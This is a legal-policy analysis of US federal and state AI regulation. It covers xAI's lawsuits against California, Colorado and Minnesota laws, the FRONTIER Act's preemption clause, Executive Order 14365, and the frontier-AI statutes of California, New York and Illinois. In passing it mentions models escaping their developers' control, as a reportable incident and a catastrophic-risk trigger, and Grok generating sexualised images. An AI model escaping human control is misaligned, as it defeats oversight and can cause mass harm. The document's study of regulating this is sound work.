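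A safety plan can contain all these kinds of statement. A developer that lists the tests it ran and their results is reporting facts about its own product. If it must describe how customers have altered its model, the requirement starts to resemble the one to report suppliers' emissions. If it must declare that the remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable, it is making a prediction on which experts disagree, much like the climate-risk report.

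California could answer that a developer's judgement about its own model is closer to a product warning than to a forecast of how the climate will affect a business. It could add that developers already publish such documents. xAI, for example, published a safety framework in December 2025, cited in a court brief by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026). But voluntary publication does not prove that a state may compel it. After *Sanchez*, a legislature would be wise to ask mainly for test results, procedures and the names of responsible officers. It could put any duty to forecast risk in a separate section, so that a court could strike down that section and leave the rest.

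An audit requirement raises fewer speech problems if the developer only has to open its records and systems, because that is mostly conduct. Requiring the developer to publish the auditor's verdict is harder to defend, especially on a contested question such as whether a model is politically biased. Audits also expose trade secrets, which can count as property under the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking private property without compensation. Requiring the auditor to keep those secrets confidential would answer much of that objection.

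### xAI v. Bonta

The Ninth Circuit already has an AI disclosure law before it, California's AB 2013, which requires much less than a safety plan. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. According to IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'*, the required details include how developers obtained the data, when they collected it, whether they modified it and whether it is under copyright.

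xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the company made three claims: that the law compels speech, that it takes property without compensation, and that it is too vague to satisfy due process. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. Its motion said that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported.

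On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction against California's training data disclosure law. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, since California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but he found its property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land. To succeed, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose qualified as trade secrets. Mondaq stresses that Bernal did not find the law constitutional. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires more than a possibility.

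On appeal, the central dispute is whether the summaries are commercial speech. Under the classic definition, commercial speech only proposes a transaction, which a summary of training data does not do. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied in its brief that this definition suits advertisements, which companies choose to publish, better than reports required by law. It compared the summary to an ingredient list. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* summarises another supporting brief, which argues for a relaxed standard whenever a law promotes accurate information about commercial products.

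The judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and appeared sceptical of xAI's position, citing the court's recent rulings on climate reports and drug prices (Atkins 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Ten days later, they had published no decision (Popular AI 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A win for California would help states that want developers to disclose facts about how they build models, but it would not settle whether states can require predictions about risk.

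The Supreme Court could change the standard for all of these laws. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies justify price increases, and drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to hear their challenge to it. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case, according to Moreno (2026), in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

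### Model outputs, code and stop orders

A stop order raises a different speech problem because it may prevent people from publishing or using something. How serious that problem is depends on whether software and its outputs count as speech, which the courts have not settled.

The best-known case on whether code is speech began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged a federal rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A district judge held that source code, the version that programmers write and read, was speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 but did not extend its reasoning to the machine-readable version. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) infers from this and later cases that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its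 weights. The paper also concludes that the amendment probably protects text that people create with a model, although the model has no speech rights of its own. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

On this view, a state could most easily defend stopping a training run, because that is a company operating machines. Shutting off a chatbot that millions of people use to write and research would affect their speech much more. An order forbidding researchers to publish a new training method would be the hardest to defend. Mark and Scher classify such an order as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts allow only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

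They are more optimistic about requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. Even if the release counts as speech, they expect courts to treat the requirement as an administrative licence and uphold it if it has proper safeguards. Both work at organisations concerned with dangerous AI, and they wrote mainly about federal regulation, so a state should not treat their prediction as settled law. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, shows what the safeguards would look like. It required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and leave the final decision to a prompt court hearing. A state could write the same protections into a stop order.

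The state's reason for the order matters too. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because Congress's fear that China could collect Americans' data was unrelated to the content of the videos. By analogy, a state should base a stop order on evidence that a model can help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, not on objections to the opinions it expresses. But a state would probably get less deference than Congress did, because the justices relied on the federal government's judgement about national security.

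### Foreign affairs and national security

Some capabilities that worry state legislators, such as skill at cyberattacks, also have military value. Manatt expects the federal government to argue that California's compute thresholds intrude on federal authority over national security. The two leading Supreme Court cases offer limited support for this argument, because in both cases the federal government had already adopted a specific policy.

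In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. After Massachusetts passed the law, Congress imposed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. The state law obstructed the federal one because the president could not relax Massachusetts's penalties when negotiating with Burma. *Crosby* therefore applies when a state law obstructs a federal statute. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, but a state AI law could still obstruct other federal statutes. For instance, a state could not make a developer publish technical details that federal export controls required it to keep from foreigners.

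*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) goes further, because no federal statute expressly conflicted with the state's law. California had required insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs. The president had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary settlement process. The Court held, 5–4, that California's law clearly conflicted with the president's foreign policy and was therefore preempted. Since that law only required disclosure, a state cannot assume that a safety-plan requirement is safe from preemption because it is mild.

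The Court narrowed the president's power in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). It held that President George W. Bush could not, by memorandum, make Texas courts obey a ruling of the International Court of Justice, and it described *Garamendi* as one of a narrow line of cases about settling claims. So a president who merely says that America must win an AI race would have a weak case against a state safety rule. The case would be stronger if the president had signed an agreement with another country on how to test frontier models and a state insisted on incompatible tests.

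State laws requiring safety plans and audits look fairly secure for now if they apply equally to American and foreign developers. A law that singled out Chinese models would be at greater risk of being struck down. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit struck down a California law that helped victims of the Armenian genocide sue insurers, without identifying a conflict with any federal policy, because it thought California was in effect conducting foreign policy.

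A stop order could also cover a model that the armed forces use. States may not regulate the federal government's operations directly, so the order would have to exempt that use. The exemption could be awkward for a state that believed the model was dangerous wherever it ran.

### Colorado and Minnesota

The federal government's first lawsuit against a state AI law relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not on foreign affairs or interstate commerce. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination that had not yet taken effect, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, the department alleged that the Act violated equal protection both by making developers discriminate by race or sex to avoid unequal results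 and by exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. The department also said that laws like Colorado's threatened national security, but its legal claim would not apply to a safety plan, audit or stop order imposed without regard to race or sex.

xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because legislators might replace the Act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) entered its order on 27 April, though news reports differ on the dates. The order suspended the deadlines in the case and gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction after Colorado adopted final rules or a new law. It also protected xAI from penalties for alleged violations up to 14 days after a decision on that injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

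On 14 May, before any court had ruled on either complaint, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to the change, because Colorado had already delayed the Act to allow time for revisions, and a working group set up by Polis had proposed substantial changes in March, before xAI sued. But litigation can put pressure on a state even if no judge decides the constitutional question.

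Minnesota went to court over its law on fake nude images, which is closer to a stop order because it restricts what an AI tool may produce. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1 after three women testified that a man they trusted had made fake pornography of them. The law bars companies from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original picture did not, with penalties of up to $500,000. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

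xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and called it an overbroad restriction on speech. The state argued in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any free-speech interest belonged to Grok's users and that xAI could simply adjust its tool. It added that xAI had attacked the law as a whole and so had to show that its unconstitutional applications outweighed the legitimate ones. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

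xAI lost at first, largely because it had waited nearly three months to sue. On 31 July Judge Donovan Frank, in *Order* (2026), refused to block the law before it took effect, and on 4 September he denied a preliminary injunction. He found no irreparable harm to xAI and a strong public interest in the law. But he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

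The Eighth Circuit changed that on 2 October by blocking the law while xAI appeals, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit* reported. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Appeals courts usually consider whether an appeal is likely to succeed before granting such an order, so the judges may have seen merit in xAI's argument. If so, the order does not show which part persuaded them. The outcome is still relevant to a state that wants to stop a frontier model, because a nearly unanimous vote and well-documented harm did not keep this law in force.

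The three xAI lawsuits have so far produced rulings on temporary relief and no final judgment on any constitutional theory:

| Theory | Result so far in the xAI lawsuits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | District judge refused to block California's AB 2013 | The Ninth Circuit's decision; whether a state may require predictions about risk |
| Taking of trade secrets | District judge found xAI's claim too abstract | Whether details of particular datasets are trade secrets |
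| Restriction of a model's outputs | Eighth Circuit blocked Minnesota's law during the appeal, without reasons | Whether outputs are speech, and whose |
| Equal protection | No ruling; Colorado replaced its Act | The whole claim |
| Dormant Commerce Clause | No ruling | How the pork decision applies to a single model sold nationwide |
| Foreign affairs | No ruling | Whether military value alone is enough to displace a state rule |

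## How Washington can override or discourage state AI laws

The federal government can act against a state AI law through statute, agency rules, conditions on federal money, lawsuits, or pressure on state politicians, in descending order of legal force. Congress can override the laws of every state at once, but it has not done so for AI. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has tried the other tools, which are quicker to use but much easier for states to resist.

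### Attempts at a statute

A preemption statute needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A budget reconciliation bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but each provision has to affect federal spending or revenue.

Supporters of preemption first tried to use budget reconciliation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. The main exception was for laws that treat AI like any other technology. Hung cites Portland's restrictions on facial recognition as an example of the local rules the ban threatened. Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on broadband money so that it would count as a budget measure, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. That margin overstates the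 opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026), voted to remove the ban after a compromise collapsed.

According to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), President Trump and House Republican leaders tried in November 2025 to add a ban on state AI regulation to the annual defence bill, which many lawmakers feel they must pass. That attempt also failed.

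The White House published its own framework for a federal law in March 2026. It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general child-protection and consumer laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The framework also opposed a new federal body to regulate AI, so state frontier laws would disappear and no new regulator would take over the oversight they provide. As a recommendation to Congress, the framework has no legal force.

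Members of Congress have proposed both strengthening and limiting federal preemption of state AI laws. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would displace state law only where it conflicts with the federal act, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. LegisLetter's *AI regulation* lists a bill by Representative Baumgartner that would write preemption into statute, and others, called the GUARDRAILS Acts, that would void the president's December order.

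The three-year freeze in the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 covered what developers do before they release a model, and Congress could have extended it. Trahan's office said the freeze would displace California's training-data law, AB 2013, and parts of its law on watermarking AI content, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could also preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

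### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

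1. what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, including their safety procedures and test results;
2. outside audits and verification of how they manage that risk; and
3. reports to government about safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or loss of control over a model.

These are central duties in state frontier laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets. Section 9's ban would be narrower than the one in the June draft, but it would be permanent because the section has no expiry date.

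The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. California might argue that its frontier law survives because it took effect in January 2026 and its obligations are therefore not new. A developer would reply that the clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and that a ban on enforcement makes little sense if existing laws are exempt. The developer probably has the better argument, especially given the sponsors' summary, but a court need not follow a summary that Congress never voted on.

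The ban would also protect companies that the federal duties do not cover. Under the bill, only frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million within three years must publish a safety plan. But section 9 would bar states from imposing duties on anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Suppose a company spends $200 million to train a model using slightly less than the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the model turns out to be good at designing pathogens. The bill would not require a safety plan, audit or incident report from the company, and no state could require one through a law aimed at AI developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, although better training methods may make smaller training runs more dangerous over time.

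The bill's timing is another weakness. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal safety plans, but section 9 has no such delay. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill overall, asked Congress in a statement carried by Capitol Releases not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are ready.

The savings clauses in section 9(c) preserve four kinds of state law:

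- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for companies and people who use AI, as long as they impose no duties on developers about training, evaluating or releasing models;
- laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems; and
- rules for the state's own purchase and use of AI.

Some provisions of a state frontier law fall outside both the ban and these clauses. Protection for employees who report dangers is one, because it is not developer disclosure, an audit, or an incident report. A state power to stop a dangerous model also falls outside those three areas. The bill makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not apply that limit to state officials. A developer could still argue that a state order obstructs the federal procedure, or that the savings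 clause on AI use shows that Congress wanted states to stay out of release decisions.

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan outlined a different version. It would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal act and displace weaker ones "to create a federal floor", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not published the text by the end of the month. The table compares how the four versions affect the duties in a typical state frontier law.

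| Provision of the state law | 2025 moratorium (ten years) | June 2026 draft (three years) | FRONTIER Act as introduced (permanent) | November 2026 floor outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Survives if more protective |
| Report incidents | Blocked | Probably blocked | Blocked | Survives if more protective |
| Undergo an outside audit | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Survives if more protective |
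| Protect whistleblowers | Probably blocked | Unclear | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Let an official stop a model | Blocked | Blocked before release, unclear afterwards | Not expressly blocked | Depends on the text |

If Congress sets a floor, courts need a way to tell whether a state law meets it, which can be difficult. Suppose the federal act gives developers three days to report a narrow set of incidents, while a state gives them 15 days to report a much wider set. The state law is stricter on scope but weaker on speed. A judge could compare the two laws provision by provision or as a whole, and that choice would decide whether the state law survives. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by requiring companies to obey both laws wherever they can.

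States would gain some enforcement power even under the bill as introduced. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue under the federal act for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

### Could Congress pass one of these bills?

States might challenge a preemption statute under the rule against commandeering. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, because Congress was giving orders to state legislatures instead of regulating private parties. Section 9(b) is also worded as an order to states, but the Court explained that wording does not decide the matter. A federal law that forbids states to regulate airline fares is valid because, in substance, it gives airlines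 a right to set their own fares. A court would probably read section 9(b) the same way, as giving developers a right to follow only federal rules in those areas.

The votes are a bigger obstacle. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan may instead advance her rewritten bill without him. They describe the year-end fight over the defence bill as one about chip exports to China. If the House does not pass the FRONTIER Act before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

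From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They can block a ceiling, and Representative Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, has said he would reject one. But they lack the 60 senators needed to end debate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a floor needs Republican votes and probably Trump's consent. Keith reported that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, told a panel on 1 December he did not expect the president to sign a comprehensive AI law within a year.

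### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulation gives some idea of which powers states could keep if Congress took over frontier AI safety. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 put the federal government in charge of nuclear safety. A 1959 amendment confirmed that states could still regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until federal authorities had approved a way to dispose of the waste permanently. Pacific Gas & Electric, a power company, argued that the law's real purpose was safety. California answered that unsolved waste problems could force plants to close and leave customers with the bill. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983). It held that the federal government had taken over the whole field of radiation safety, but that states could still decide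 whether they needed a plant and could afford it. The Court accepted California's economic explanation and declined to search for the legislators' true motive.

A year later the Court decided *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). Plutonium from an Oklahoma plant had contaminated Karen Silkwood, who worked in the plant's laboratory, and a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. Such awards work much like safety regulation because they punish companies for unsafe conduct. The Court still held, by five votes to four, that federal law allowed the award. Congress had long assumed that injured people could sue under state law, and had passed an act in 1957 to manage the cost of such claims.

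The two cases suggest that a state barred from writing safety rules for frontier models could still regulate the power supply and cost of data centres, and that its courts could still award damages to victims. The FRONTIER Act protects licensed auditors from most lawsuits under state law but gives developers no such immunity, so a court could infer that Congress expected developers to remain liable, which would help those victims. The analogy with nuclear power is limited, because a state can keep out a nuclear plant by refusing it, but refusing a data centre does not protect the state from a model trained elsewhere.

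### Agency rules and Executive Order 14365

A federal agency can also displace state law, but only within the powers that Congress has given it. The Constitution ranks federal statutes and treaties above state law but does not mention executive orders, so an order displaces state law only if it relies on power that the president has from the Constitution or a statute. No statute lets him cancel state AI laws. In December 2025, Butler wrote that the president cannot "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

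Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, therefore works through instructions to federal officials. It told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposed statement used Colorado's AI Act as an example of a law that is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", although Colorado had replaced that Act seven weeks earlier.

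The statement would leave state laws in force. A company could cite the statement in court, but the judge would still have to find a real conflict between the state law and the federal statute. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared that its approval of drug labels overrode state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and upheld the damages awarded to a Vermont musician who had lost part of an arm.

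A formal rule would have more force, but the agency would still need the authority to make it. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to bar states from adopting their own rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. The commission had given up its main source of authority to regulate the subject, so it could not stop states from regulating it.

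Even a final FTC statement would pose little threat to a frontier AI law. The commission's theory concerns laws that push a model towards misleading answers, and a duty to publish accurate safety test results or report a stolen model does not require anyone to deceive consumers.

### Conditions on federal money

The broadband money that the December order withholds from states with "onerous" AI laws comes from BEAD, a federal programme of about $42 billion. Only the part a state does not need for building networks is at risk. Such a condition leaves the state's AI law in force but makes the state choose between the law and the money.

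Congress often attaches conditions to federal money to influence state law. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. A condition must serve the general welfare, be clear to the states when they accept the money, relate to the programme's purpose, and not require anything unconstitutional. It also must not amount to compulsion. The Court first found compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where Congress had threatened to withdraw all of a state's funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, unless the state expanded it. Medicaid funding made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget, while the highway money in *Dole* was less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget.

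Leftover broadband money is much closer in size to the highway funds, so a state would probably not win by claiming compulsion. It has better arguments under the other tests. When Congress created the programme in 2021, it did not tell states they might lose money over their AI laws, and the connection between a broadband subsidy and a developer's safety plan is weak.

In addition, Congress wrote the drinking-age condition itself, whereas the president added the AI condition. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised it. A state could make the same argument against the AI condition, unless Congress enacted that condition.

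Only Congress can remove that objection, and even then some states would give up the money. Losing the grant would mostly hurt rural broadband projects and other local uses, while the benefit of a frontier law is spread across the country. A state with a large unspent grant and no developers would have the strongest reason to give in.

### Federal lawsuits

To block a state law, the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, which the order created, has to show that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. A conflict with the president's policy is not enough. The state may enforce the law until a judge blocks it.

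A lawsuit is also slow, and its effect is narrow. A judgment against Colorado would not invalidate a different statute in New York, although an appeals court's reasoning would bind the lower federal courts in its region. The federal government also risks a ruling that upholds one state's safety-plan requirement, which would encourage other states to copy it. For Washington, the main attraction of a lawsuit is that it can pressure a legislature before any ruling.

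### Pressure on state politicians

The federal government can ask a state legislature to drop a bill without making a legal case against it. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, then a member of the Utah House, proposed HB 286, which resembled the frontier AI laws of larger states. It would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It also called for child-protection plans for widely used chatbots and would have let whistleblowers sue.

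On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate, a fellow Republican, about HB 286, a state AI bill. It said the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

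The White House letter probably contributed to the bill's defeat, given its timing and recipient, but many state bills fail without outside pressure. Fiefia, who unseated an incumbent Republican state senator in June with 69.5 percent of the primary vote, told the December panel that he would bring the bill back in the coming session.

Unlike the legal tools, this kind of pressure works before a law exists, and no court is likely to review a letter from the White House. But it depends on state politicians needing the president's goodwill. Trump has much less influence over Democrats, who gained six governorships in November 2026 for a total of 30, according to Lau and colleagues.

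### A ceiling or a floor?

Supporters of a ceiling want one set of rules for a product that companies sell everywhere. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, said that the United States should not fall behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, gave the December panel an example of conflicting rules: some states require online services to check users' ages but restrict collection of the personal information needed to do so. He added that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance costs too much. He said he wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake".

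Supporters of a floor also want a national law but do not trust Congress to keep it strong. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called in 2025 for "strong, enforceable national protections as a regulatory floor". Butler told the panel that Congress should find the best protections in state law and match them. Courts could then resolve direct contradictions case by case. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the draft's preemption clause in court to attack other state laws.

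Schruers's examples are more persuasive for consumer products than for frontier models. A small business does not spend $1 billion developing AI, and a large developer can send similar incident reports to several governments. The case for a federal ceiling is stronger where a second set of rules could undermine the first, as when two states require incompatible safety tests before release. Congress could preempt such rules and leave state reporting duties in place.

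Another argument for a ceiling is political. Companies and their allies in Congress may accept annual audits and federal emergency orders only in return for freedom from state rules. If so, insisting on a floor could leave the country with no federal law, and people outside the few states with frontier statutes would have no safety law of their own. Delay makes such a deal harder to reach because more states adopt laws they will want to keep, as Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

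The choice between a federal ceiling and a federal floor depends largely on how good the federal rules are and whether the government enforces them. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give the Commerce Department powers that no state has, including emergency orders over development anywhere in the country. But if the department did not use those powers, a ceiling would prevent states from imposing their own audits or reporting duties instead. A floor would keep state rules available as a backup, with some duplication that the largest developers can handle.

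## State laws on frontier developers: safety plans and incident reports

The state rules at stake in the fight over preemption come mainly from three statutes: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. They require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and to report serious incidents to the state. None of them limits how dangerous a frontier model may be. California's law was in force in 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

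### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, an earlier and stronger California bill, would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, build a way to shut their models down and face clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it. In his 2024 veto message, Governor Newsom called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). He also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people false confidence about smaller ones.

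The experts he then appointed published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Their approach was "trust but verify". Developers know far more about their models than any government does, so the law should make them share that knowledge and let outsiders check it. The report cited cigarette companies as a warning, because they had kept their own research on the harm of smoking from the public. Its near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

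State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on those priorities, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law does more to implement the "trust" half of the formula than the "verify" half. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but SB 53 doesn't require it to hire any. The law also still focuses on the largest models, an approach Newsom had criticised a year earlier. Legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller or less advanced models may become dangerous and may need another law.

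New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it in December after negotiating changes, and she signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the Act much closer to SB 53. It adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation (it had been $10 million) and $3 million for each later one (it had been $30 million), as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. The final Act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

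Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. The Springfield Business Journal described it as modelled on the other two laws, though it adds a requirement for a yearly outside audit starting in 2028.

### What developers must publish and report

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds.

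The revenue test leaves a gap. A start-up that raises $3 billion from investors and trains a model above the computing threshold, but has almost no sales, does not need a safety plan. It must still report serious incidents and publish a short notice with each model, giving facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. But it would not face a fine under SB 53 or the RAISE Act for hiding an incident, because their penalties for that apply only to large developers.

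A large developer's safety plan, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework, must cover ten subjects. They include how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The statutes let each company set its own safety thresholds. Two developers could both comply even if one treats a model as dangerous once it helps a novice with a single step in making a pathogen and the other waits until the model can guide the whole process.

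With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Large developers send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries may be the most valuable information the state receives, because a company can use a new model internally for some time before the public hears of it. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change.

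All three statutes, like the Obernolte–Trahan draft, set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Under California's statute, a model's help with a chemical or biological weapon matters only if it could lead to harm on that scale. The same condition applies when a model escapes the control of its developer or user. Losses to shareholders don't count as property damage. Press summaries are not always reliable. CalMatters, for instance, left serious injuries out of California's threshold and treated chemical and biological weapons as a separate trigger.

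| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans from 2028 |
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Also more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
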